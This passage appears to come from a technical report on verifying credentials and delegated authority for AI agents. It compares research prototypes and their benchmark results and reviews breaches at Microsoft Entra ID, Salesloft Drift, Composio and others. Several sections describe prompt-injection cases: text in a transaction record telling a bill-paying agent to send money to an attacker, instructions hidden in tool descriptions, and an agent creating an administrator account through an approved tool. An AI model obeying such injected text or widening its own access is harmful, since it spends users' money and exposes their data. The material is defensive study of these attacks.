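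AP2 has the opposite gap. It leaves agent identification to the shopping protocol around it, so a merchant can confirm that a basket is within the buyer's limits without learning which company runs the agent. The two checks complement each other, and a merchant could require both.

With x401, a service asks the agent for proof of who authorised it. This could let a shop identify a person responsible for the agent, which a signed web request alone doesn't do. But proof that Alice authorised the agent doesn't establish that she wanted these shoes at this price, so the shop would still need something like a mandate.

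### What is available and what people use

Developers can run AP2 today, but mostly as a demonstration. Google's sample agents shop with simulated payment companies, so no money changes hands. The documentation still describes purchases that users fully delegate to agents as coming in the near future. Google also has a feature that buys things on shops' websites at the user's direction. It describes this feature as separate from the Universal Commerce Protocol, so those purchases aren't evidence that anyone is checking mandates.

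Mastercard published the Verifiable Intent specification with working code. It planned to integrate the specification into Agent Pay, its service for purchases by agents, in the following months, according to Mobile ID World's *Mastercard and Google Put Passkeys at the Heart of AI Payments*. Fiserv, IBM, Checkout.com and others supported the initiative, but their support doesn't show that they had started checking mandates. By late April, the project had 47 stars and 21 open issues on GitHub.

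Agent Pay was already available when Verifiable Intent was published. Eco, which sells payment software, says Agent Pay launched for Citi and US Bank cardholders in September 2025 and for the rest of the United States in November, though these dates don't show how many people used it. Because the launch came months before Verifiable Intent was published, a purchase through Agent Pay doesn't by itself show that anyone compared the basket with limits the user had signed.

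## Three prototypes: changed tools, verification cost and hijacked agents

A $200 spending limit will still mean $200 next week, but what an agent can do under a credential that lists tools may change. A tool's operator can change what the tool does after the user signs the credential, and the agent may find new tools while it works. In either case, the signature and expiry date remain valid even though the agent can now do more than the user agreed to.

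### Binding a certificate to a tool list

Suppose a company certifies a coding agent with one tool for writing code and another for running tests. While it works, the agent connects to a server through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, and starts using a web browser that the server offers. An ordinary certificate wouldn't reveal that the agent now has a third tool.

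A2Auth, a research system by Ziling Zhou, puts a hash of the agent's whole tool list in its certificate. The list includes each tool's version, its permissions and a hash of its code. The verifier recomputes the hash from the tools the agent has now and requires

SHA-256(current tool list) = hash in the certificate

The software sorts the list first, because the same tools in a different order would give a different hash. In Zhou's prototype, a tool call goes through five steps:

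1. Parse the request (0.02 ms).
2. Verify the certificate chain (0.097 ms). Every signature must pass, back to a trusted root, and each agent's constraints must be at least as strict as its parent's.
3. Compare the two hashes (less than 0.001 ms).
4. Check the agent's access token, which works only for that agent (0.05 ms).
5. Add a signed record of the call to a log (0.448 ms).

The total is about 0.62 ms, while a typical MCP call takes 50 to 500 ms. The time for step 3 excludes computing the hash, which takes only about 0.005 ms for ten tools.

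Zhou tested the system on a research assistant made up of five agents running on Claude models. In 90 ordinary runs, with 630 tool calls, it raised no false alarms and added about 10 ms to runs that lasted about a minute. (Ninety runs can't rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.) Zhou then staged seven attacks, and A2Auth detected them all:

| Staged attack | What revealed it |
|---|---|
| an agent uses a tool outside its list | tool list |
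| someone replaces a tool's code | hash of the tool list |
| an agent runs a different model from the certified one | model named in the certificate |
| an agent delegates without a valid certificate | certificate chain |
| a chain exceeds its maximum depth | constraints |
| someone edits the log | hashes that link the log records |
| a certified agent returns the attacker's text | running the model again |

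By Zhou's count, OAuth would have detected none of the seven attacks. But OAuth isn't designed to check an agent's model or its tools' code, and Zhou chose the attacks.

A matching hash shows only that the list hasn't changed, not that the tools behave as described. When a tool runs on another company's server, the verifier usually can't hash its code, so the list contains only what the company publishes, such as the tool's name, version and arguments. If the company behind a reporting tool started keeping a copy of every report, the hash would stay the same.

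Zhou suggests catching hidden changes by running the declared model again on the recorded input and comparing the two outputs character by character. This works best with models that give nearly the same output each time they get the same input. In Zhou's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an average match of 0.987 out of 1, while Kimi K2.5 averaged 0.169. The last attack in the table failed a threshold of 0.85, but Claude Sonnet 4 averaged only 0.823 against its own earlier answers, so some of its answers would fail even when nothing had been changed.

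Running the model again doesn't help much against prompt injection. The recorded input includes the malicious text, so a model that followed it the first time would probably follow it again, and the outputs would match. Investigators can use Zhou's log to help find where the text came in, but only after the attack.

Programmers who install the released package get less protection than these tests suggest. By default, version 0.1.0 of A2Auth only warns when the tool list doesn't match, and lets the call go ahead. According to the documentation, it fails open because people uninstall security tools that cause outages. In the documentation's sample output, the software skips both the tool check and the log because the component that connects them to Python isn't available yet.

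### Which changes need a new approval

Because the hash changes whenever a tool does, somebody has to certify the agent again after every update. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, would need about 520 certificate operations a year. A computer can do these in a fraction of a second, but a person may have to decide whether each update is acceptable. Zhou proposes certificates that renew automatically. This would save the work but could also approve changes that the hash was meant to catch.

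In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) looked for a way to ask only about updates that give the agent more authority. One of their examples is Desktop Commander, an MCP server that lets agents run commands on a computer. In version 0.1.34, its command tool accepted a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 also let the agent choose the shell, the program that interprets the command. Every old call still worked, so programmers would consider the update compatible. But a rule that blocks dangerous commands in one shell may miss them in another.

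Their test compares the old and new definitions of a tool much as Niyikiza's verifier compares a parent token with its child. Let V(a, S) be the set of values that argument a can take under definition S. If S is the old definition and S′ the new one, the agent keeps its approval only if

V(a, S′) ⊆ V(a, S) for every argument a

The old command tool rejected any argument it didn't list, so calls couldn't include a shell argument. The new version allows any text for that argument, so the software asks the user again. It also asks when one argument restricts another, because it can't compare the two separately.

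Ameur and colleagues applied the test to 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026. They found 580 changes to tools' arguments that kept all old calls working, and 412 of these allowed something new. Many of the 412 were harmless, such as a wider choice of filters, but at least 76 added or widened an argument that affects what the tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs. These changes were concentrated in a few servers, so the rate on other servers could be very different.

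The next table shows how often a user who had approved every tool in the sample would have to approve one again:

| When the software asks again | Requests | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| after any change to the tool's definition | 2,004 | 807 concern only a title or description |
| after any change to the arguments | 1,197 | asks even when an update only removes options |
| when the new arguments allow more (SchemaCaps) | 645 | ignores changes to descriptions |
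| when old calls would stop working | 617 | silently accepts all 412 widenings |

SchemaCaps requires only 28 more questions than the compatibility rule and catches all 412 widenings. But it ignores tool descriptions, where an attacker can hide instructions for the model. 645 questions may still be enough to make people approve without reading.

Missing values caused errors here too. In a test on 600 artificial changes, 330 widened the agent's authority, and an earlier version of the rule let 27 of them through. In 24 of the 27, the update had removed an argument that was required or had a default value. The server then sets the value itself, possibly to one the user never allowed. After a fix, none of the widening changes got through.

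Ameur and colleagues also examined eight products that connect to MCP servers or scan them. They could determine the behaviour of six, and none of those required a new approval when a tool's arguments widened. The code editor VS Code, for example, links each approval to the tool's name, so the approval remains valid after any update that keeps the name.

An agent can gain authority without any change to its tools. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) points out that a call through an approved tool can create a new account or credential. An agent with a tool for managing cloud servers might create an administrator account and then use it directly. Its tool list would still match the hash in its certificate.

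### How long verification takes

*AIP*, a design by Sunil Prakash that shares its name with Singla's registry proposal, includes detailed measurements of the overhead of these checks. It uses two kinds of token. A compact token is a signed JSON Web Token for an agent that calls a tool directly. A chained token uses the Biscuit format and adds a signed block for each delegation. Each block names both agents, narrows the permissions and must include a reason for the delegation. The last agent can add a final block with the result and the cost, although this is only the agent's own account.

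Prakash ran the tests on a computer with an Apple M3 Max chip. Over 1,000 repetitions, verifying a 356-byte compact token took an average of 0.049 ms in Rust and 0.189 ms in Python. In 99% of the repetitions it took no more than 0.059 ms and 0.231 ms. For chained tokens, Prakash averaged 100 repetitions at each length:

| Delegations | Size, Python | Size, Rust | Verification, Python | Verification, Rust |
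|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 444 bytes | 520 bytes | 0.110 ms | 0.188 ms |
| 1 | 832 bytes | 940 bytes | 0.178 ms | 0.292 ms |
| 2 | 1,172 bytes | 1,316 bytes | 0.248 ms | 0.403 ms |
| 3 | 1,512 bytes | 1,696 bytes | 0.315 ms | 0.516 ms |
| 4 | 1,856 bytes | 2,072 bytes | 0.379 ms | 0.625 ms |
| 5 | 2,196 bytes | 2,448 bytes | 0.447 ms | 0.745 ms |

The first delegation adds 388 bytes in Python and 420 in Rust, and each later one adds 340 to 380. Even the longest chain is under 2.5 KB, well within the 8 KB that web servers commonly allow for headers. Each delegation also adds about 0.07 ms of checking time in Python and 0.11 ms in Rust. Unlike with compact tokens, Rust is slower here because its Biscuit library evaluates the token's rules more thoroughly.

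Prakash then measured whole tool calls, with the agent and the tool on the same computer. A call without authentication took 0.301 ms. A compact token added 0.222 ms and a chained token added 0.180 ms. When two agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash shared a task, creating, delegating and verifying the token took 2.35 ms of the 2,749 ms total, or 0.086%. Verification alone averaged 1.455 ms in that test, about twice the slowest figure in the table, but that average comes from only ten runs.

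None of these tests used a connection between two data centres. A single 50 ms lookup of an agent's status, as in Singla's registry design, would take 67 times as long as verifying the longest chain in Rust. Avoiding lookups would therefore speed up checks more than shortening chains. *AIP* avoids some lookups because its software never checks a revocation list, although the design allows for one. It relies instead on tokens that last less than an hour.

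Prakash also tried six attacks, 100 times each:

- using a tool outside the grant
- delegating too many times
- presenting an expired token
- signing with the wrong key
- altering a token
- delegating without giving a reason

The software refused all 600 attempts, while a service using plain JSON Web Tokens refused 400. Repeating the attempts adds little evidence, because the same check on the same kind of token should give the same result every time. The 200 attempts that the plain service accepted either exceeded the depth limit or gave no reason, and Prakash added both of those rules. Niyikiza's tokens, which are also JSON Web Tokens, do have a depth limit. The rule requiring a reason is weak, since a single letter would satisfy it.

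A chained token can also include a spending limit, and a delegation fails if it raises that limit. But when the agent uses a tool, the verifier checks only that the limit isn't negative. Other software must track what the agent has spent. Prakash also treats an agent that uses its permitted tools for a harmful purpose as out of scope, because nothing in the token would be wrong.

### Hijacked agents with valid credentials

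Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill. The agent reads the account's recent transactions, one of which contains a hidden instruction to send money to an attacker. If the agent obeys, it presents a genuine credential that allows payments. The signature and delegation chain are valid, nothing in the chain has been revoked, and the agent holds the right key.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe a system that decides on each tool call separately. The agent has no standing permission to pay. For each call it states a purpose and asks a policy engine, which is ordinary software outside the language model, for a short-lived token. In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and allows one payment. The policy engine issues it only if all of these are true:

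1. AgentCap hasn't suspended the agent.
2. The tool is in the catalogue.
3. Protected arguments, such as the payee, have support from a trusted source.
4. The stated purpose is one that the policy allows for this tool.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent already holds any permission that this one depends on. To send money, it must be able to read the balance.
7. The token wouldn't give the agent a forbidden combination, such as reading customer data and sending messages outside the company.

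The agent writes its own statement of purpose, so a hijacked agent can claim to be paying a bill. The third condition stops the theft. AgentCap records where each value came from, and treats the user's instruction as trusted and the free text in a transaction record as untrusted. If the attacker's account number appears only in that text, the policy engine refuses the payment, but it would still allow a payment to someone the user had named.

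A second program, the gateway, checks the token just before the call. It verifies the signature, expiry, revocation status and remaining number of calls, and confirms that the right agent is using the token for the right tool. An agent can delegate its token to another agent in the same session. If a, r, b, e and d are the parent's action, resource, number of calls, expiry and remaining depth, the child's values must satisfy

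a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

The action and resource have to stay the same when an agent delegates, so an agent with access to a folder couldn't pass on access to just one file, although Niyikiza's tokens would allow this. The gateway checks the signature, narrowing and revocation status of every link, from the last agent back to the policy engine. It never reuses an earlier result, so revoking any link stops the next call.

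The trust score starts at 0.8. Each suspicious event, including any request that AgentCap refuses, multiplies it by 0.7, while each normal result closes 1% of the gap to 1. After three suspicious events the score is 0.8 × 0.7³ = 0.274, and AgentCap suspends the agent. The sample banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money, so one mistaken refusal would block an honest agent's payments until it had completed 79 normal actions.

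### How much AgentCap reduced the harm

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao used two public tests in which malicious instructions are hidden in the data that agents read. AgentDojo has 949 attacked tasks in banking, travel, workplace messaging and office work, and InjecAgent has 1,054. They ran each test with two OpenAI models, with and without AgentCap:

| Test and model | Successful attacks, without | Successful attacks, with | Tasks completed under attack, without | Tasks completed under attack, with |
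|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61% | 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 75.68% | 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10% | 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 72.96% | 65.37% |

For example, AgentCap cut successful attacks on GPT-4o from 245 to 91 on InjecAgent. It also blocked some legitimate work. When there was no attack, the task completion rate on AgentDojo fell by 3.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 7.2 for GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent, it fell by 11.7 points for GPT-4o and 5.9 for GPT-5.4.

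They also compared AgentCap with Progent, an earlier system that has the language model write a policy for each task. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, agents under Progent completed 68.04% of tasks when not attacked and 59.64% when attacked, while agents under AgentCap completed 78.35% and 74.88%. More attacks also succeeded against Progent. But the comparison favours AgentCap because its developers wrote its policies beforehand, using AgentDojo's descriptions of its tools and tasks. A company that doesn't know what its users will ask for would find such policies harder to write.

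Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o only tried to make the agent say something, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others succeeded because the policy didn't protect the argument that the attacker changed, or didn't mark the field with the malicious value as untrusted. If the policies were the same for both models, as they seem to have been, those gaps were still open when GPT-5.4 scored zero, so part of that result is probably because the model is harder to fool. Each figure also comes from a single run, and both tests are older than AgentCap, so nobody designed the attacks to get around it.

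It's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from narrow grants, because Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao didn't repeat the full tests with individual checks switched off. A smaller experiment suggests that short lifetimes and call limits do little by themselves. In it, an agent tried to make three malicious calls during a task. All three succeeded when the agent had standing access to its tools. A version that limited only the lifetime and number of calls let eight calls through, including malicious ones, before the allowance ran out. The full system blocked all three malicious calls and still let the agent finish its task.

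The extra checks are quick. Issuing a token took a median of 0.067 ms, verifying one took 0.080 ms, and verifying a three-level chain took 0.151 ms.

But a service at another company couldn't easily check where a payee came from, which is the most important check here. AgentCap can trace a payee's source because it records what the agent reads. The rental service receives only the credential and the request, so it can't determine whether the payee came from Alice or a malicious web page. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave delegation between separately run agents and servers to future work.

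Alice could name the payee in the grant, for example with one of Niyikiza's exact constraints, and the rental service would then refuse any other payee. But she can't settle every detail in advance without doing the agent's job herself. If she leaves the choice of car to the agent, an attacker who hijacks it can still book the most expensive one within her limit.

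## Two breaches: a check left out and a stolen token that passed

AgentCap measured staged attacks, but in 2025 credential checks failed twice in systems that companies use every day. A Microsoft service accepted tokens from the wrong organisation, though a researcher reported the flaw before any known attack. A month later, thieves used genuine tokens to copy customer records from many companies at once.

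### The organisation that Microsoft didn't check

Microsoft Entra ID manages sign-ins for organisations that use Microsoft's cloud services. Each organisation has its own separate area, called a tenant, with its own users and administrators. Dirk-jan Mollema, in *One Token to rule them all*, describes finding a way to act as any user in almost any other organisation's tenant, including its most powerful administrators. (Mollema couldn't test the separate clouds that Microsoft runs for some governments, and thinks they were probably safe from an attack that started outside them.)

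The flaw was in credentials that Microsoft's own services use with each other, and no AI agent was involved. When the email service Exchange needs something from another service on a user's behalf, it can get a signed credential called an Actor token. Exchange puts the Actor token inside a second token, which names the user. The second token is unsigned, so a service that gets one Actor token can act for any user it names over the next 24 hours, without telling the issuer which ones.

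Azure AD Graph, an older interface for managing Entra ID, accepted these tokens. It didn't properly check which tenant the Actor token came from, so it missed a simple comparison:

tenant in the outer token = tenant in the Actor token

The verifier failed the seventh check, whether every link in the chain is sound. An Actor token from one organisation gave no authority over another, so the outer token claimed more authority than its sender held. The verifier also only partly made the fourth check, whether the token is meant for this verifier. The Actor token named the right service, but that service held data for many organisations and needed to check that the token was meant for this particular organisation. The signed part of the token even included the tenant's identifier.

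A service that accepts agents could make the same mistake with any of the designs above. Suppose a car rental company has accounts for 50 businesses and trusts a root key from each. If its software checks only that a chain starts with one of the 50 keys, an agent from one business could book cars on another's account. The software also has to check that the key belongs to the business that will pay.

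Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025. Microsoft released a worldwide fix on 17 July and confirmed on 23 July that it had resolved the issue. On 6 August, it also stopped applications from using credentials stored in a customer's tenant to get Actor tokens for this interface. On 4 September, it published the flaw in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-55241.

Microsoft's *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025) rates the severity at 10.0, the maximum, and requires no action from customers. OpenCVE's *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025) lists the first published score as 9.0. Microsoft raised the score on 18 September, the day after Mollema's account appeared, by changing its rating of the attack's complexity from high to low.

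Microsoft lists the flaw as not exploited, and SecurityWeek reported that neither Microsoft nor Mollema had found evidence of an attack. Customers can't fully confirm this themselves, because getting an Actor token left no log, and neither did reading data through Azure AD Graph. An intruder could have copied a list of an organisation's users through Azure AD Graph without leaving a trace there. Changes usually did leave a record, with an unusual combination of an administrator's username and the name of a Microsoft service. Mollema published a search for such records, but customers have to rely on Microsoft's internal monitoring to detect intruders who only read data.

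### How thieves used Drift's tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent that talks to visitors on companies' websites. Salesloft, which makes sales software, acquired the company behind it in 2024. Customers often connect Drift to Salesforce, where they keep sales records and support cases, and Drift stores an OAuth token for each connection.

According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to the company's GitHub account from March to June 2025. The intruder then got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens for customers' connections. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's report on the theft, describe what happened next:

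| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 August | first known use of the tokens to copy Salesforce data |
| 9 August | the intruder reads email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts |
| 18 August | last known theft of Salesforce data in this campaign |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce |
| 28 August | Google confirms the email theft and revokes the tokens for Drift Email |

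Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The figure isn't a count of companies that had confirmed a loss.

The thieves copied support cases, contact details and sales records, then searched them for passwords and access keys to other systems. Cloudflare, the internet infrastructure company, dated the activity against it to 9–17 August. It found 104 working API tokens for its own services in the stolen data, according to Hackread's *Cloudflare Confirms Data Breach Tied to Salesloft Drift and Salesforce*. People sometimes paste such tokens into support requests. Cloudflare replaced all 104 and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

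The revocation on 20 August may have prevented further thefts from Salesforce, but it came two days after the last known one. It also didn't cover every service. Salesloft at first believed that only customers with a Salesforce connection were affected, and the email tokens stayed valid for another eight days. Customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to revoke those keys themselves.

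### Why Salesforce accepted the tokens

Larsen and colleagues found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform. The tokens were genuine, nobody had revoked them yet, and they gave access to the data the thieves requested. A check of the delegation chain would also have passed, because each customer had given Drift this access.

The only difference between the thieves and Drift was their identity, which Salesforce couldn't determine from a bearer token. Of the verifier's questions, only the eighth, whether the presenter holds the right key, could have revealed that difference.

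The thieves took the tokens from storage and didn't have to trick the chat agent. The theft is therefore good evidence that storing agents' credentials is dangerous, but we can learn little from it about how easily someone could hijack an agent. A conventional program with the same tokens would have been just as exposed.

### What each check would have done

The table gives the likely effect of adding each check to the systems as they were. The evidence varies in quality. Some entries draw on Okta's and Sophos's experience of the Drift theft, but most of the others are inferences from how the tokens worked.

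| Check | Entra ID flaw | Drift theft |
|---|---|---|
| compare the token's organisation with the customer's | prevents it | no effect |
| bind the token to the caller's key | no effect | prevents reuse elsewhere, if the key is safe |
| accept only known network addresses | no effect, because the tokens bypassed customers' access rules | prevents it, as at Okta |
| narrow the permissions | limits the harm | limits the harm |
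| shorten lifetimes | almost no effect | limits the harm, if refresh tokens expire too |
| keep better logs | helps to detect and investigate it | helps to detect and investigate it |

An organisation check, which compares the two tenants, would have stopped the Entra ID attack at the first request. It wouldn't have helped with Drift, because the thieves used each customer's token to reach that customer's data.

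Microsoft's design left the outer token unsigned, but a signature from the calling service wouldn't have fixed the flaw. An attacker could start with a genuine credential in their own tenant, so they could also have produced a genuine signature, and the tenant would still have been wrong. A signature from Microsoft's token issuer could have worked, because the issuer could have refused a user from another organisation.

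In Drift's case, Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) recommends DPoP, an OAuth method for proof of possession. Okta sells software that supports DPoP, but the reasoning is sound, because a copied token would have been useless without Drift's private key. But the intruder was inside Drift's cloud systems and could have copied the key too if Drift had stored it beside the tokens. A hardware device that signs requests but never releases its key would have given better protection. The intruder would then have had to make every request through Drift's systems, and would have lost access to customers' data once Salesloft shut them out.

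Okta also used Drift, and someone tried to use a stolen Drift token to get into its Salesforce account. The attempts failed because Okta had configured Salesforce to accept connections only from approved network addresses. Okta found the attempts in its logs and matched them to details Google had published about the thieves. This is the best evidence of what would have worked, because the same campaign failed against a company with one additional check.

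The check worked because the thieves sent their requests from unapproved addresses, including through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. They might have been able to use an approved address if they had sent the requests from inside Drift's systems. Salesloft had a fixed list of addresses for Drift's traffic, so other customers could have set the same rule if the service they connected to allowed it. CyberScoop reported that few companies do this because it takes a lot of manual work and needs help from every supplier. Okta adds that many online services don't offer the option.

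The security company Sophos (2025) says it greatly reduced the risk to its customers' data by using Drift without connecting it directly to Salesforce. A company that needed the connection could have given Drift permission to read contacts but not support cases. If Cloudflare had done this, the thieves could still have taken names and email addresses, but not the text in which customers had pasted their API tokens. Whether Drift would still have been useful depends on what each company wanted from it.

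In the Entra ID case, Microsoft could have barred services from acting as administrators. An attacker could then still have read a great deal as an ordinary user, but couldn't have taken control of the tenant.

Shortening an Actor token's lifetime from 24 hours to five minutes would have achieved little. An attacker could have requested another, and Mollema estimates that a single token would have been enough to gather, within minutes, the information needed to take over most tenants in the world.

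Drift's tokens included refresh tokens, which a program uses to get a new access token when the old one expires, so a one-hour limit on access tokens wouldn't reliably have ended the thieves' access. If the refresh tokens had expired after, say, a week, the thieves would have had less time, but each customer's administrator would have had to approve Drift again every week. The thieves could also have stolen the new tokens if they could still get into Drift's systems.

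Faster detection would have helped more. In the exposure-window calculation, about 12 days passed before anyone revoked the Salesforce tokens. Cloudflare saw the first signs of reconnaissance on 9 August, and the thieves exported its data on 17 August, so revoking the token in the first week would have prevented the theft. Cloudflare didn't hear from Salesloft and Salesforce until six days after the export, according to Decipher's *Cloudflare Details Salesloft Drift Breach* (2025).

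The Drift thieves deleted records of the export jobs they had run, but Salesforce's logs survived, so Cloudflare could reconstruct the attack, work out what the thieves had taken and warn its customers. Organisations had no equivalent record to show whether somebody had read their Entra ID data. Logging doesn't block requests, though, and in the Drift case people examined the logs closely only after the data had been stolen.

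### Similar breaches in 2026

In May 2026, an intruder broke into Composio, a company that stores credentials for AI agents and attaches them to the agents' calls to other services. This breach is more relevant to agent credentials than the Drift theft, because Composio's main business is supplying agents with delegated access. Composio (2026) reported leaks from 5,001 GitHub connections and a few dozen others, about 0.3% of its active connections. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) confirms that the breach reached some of its customers' GitHub tokens.

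But Composio's bulletin doesn't establish what data the intruder took with those tokens, so the Drift theft is stronger evidence of actual loss. The Composio breach better illustrates the risk of storing many users' credentials in one place, as Sweeney's proposed delegation server would. The intruder got in through an internal AI tool that monitored Composio's systems, then registered malicious tools to gain more access.

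The clean-up also exposed some limits of revocation. Composio could not revoke every token itself, and estimated that this affected fewer than 5% of connections. In some cases Google's systems rejected requests to revoke a token that still worked, and an administrator had to remove the app instead. Deleting a connection in Composio didn't necessarily cancel the token at the other service, so a customer who only deleted the connection could have left the thief with access.

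Composio then restricted each customer's existing API keys to the network addresses that customer had used in the two weeks before the breach. This blocked some legitimate customers, such as those whose addresses had changed. Composio told them to add the new address or, if they had no fixed address, to create a key without the restriction and therefore without its protection.

A breach at Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, also began with an AI tool. Vercel (2026) traced it to Context.ai, which one of its employees used. The attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, got into Vercel's systems and read some customers' stored settings, which can include passwords and access keys. Context.ai said that the attacker appeared to have used a stolen OAuth token to enter Vercel's Workspace, according to The Hacker News (2026). Vercel itself wasn't a customer of Context.ai.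 Vercel closed the incident on 16 October. It describes those first affected only as a limited subset of customers, so it's hard to compare the damage with the Drift theft.

Klue, a market research platform, suffered a theft in June much like Drift's, though an AI agent was not central to it. FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* reports that more than a dozen organisations confirmed they were affected. The attackers got in with an old credential that Klue had created for a prototype and then abandoned, according to Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected*. They changed Klue's software to collect its customers' OAuth tokens. In the Drift case, Secureworks, a security company that had stopped using Drift, had shut down its account and all its connections in April 2025, four months before the thieves began using the Drift tokens.
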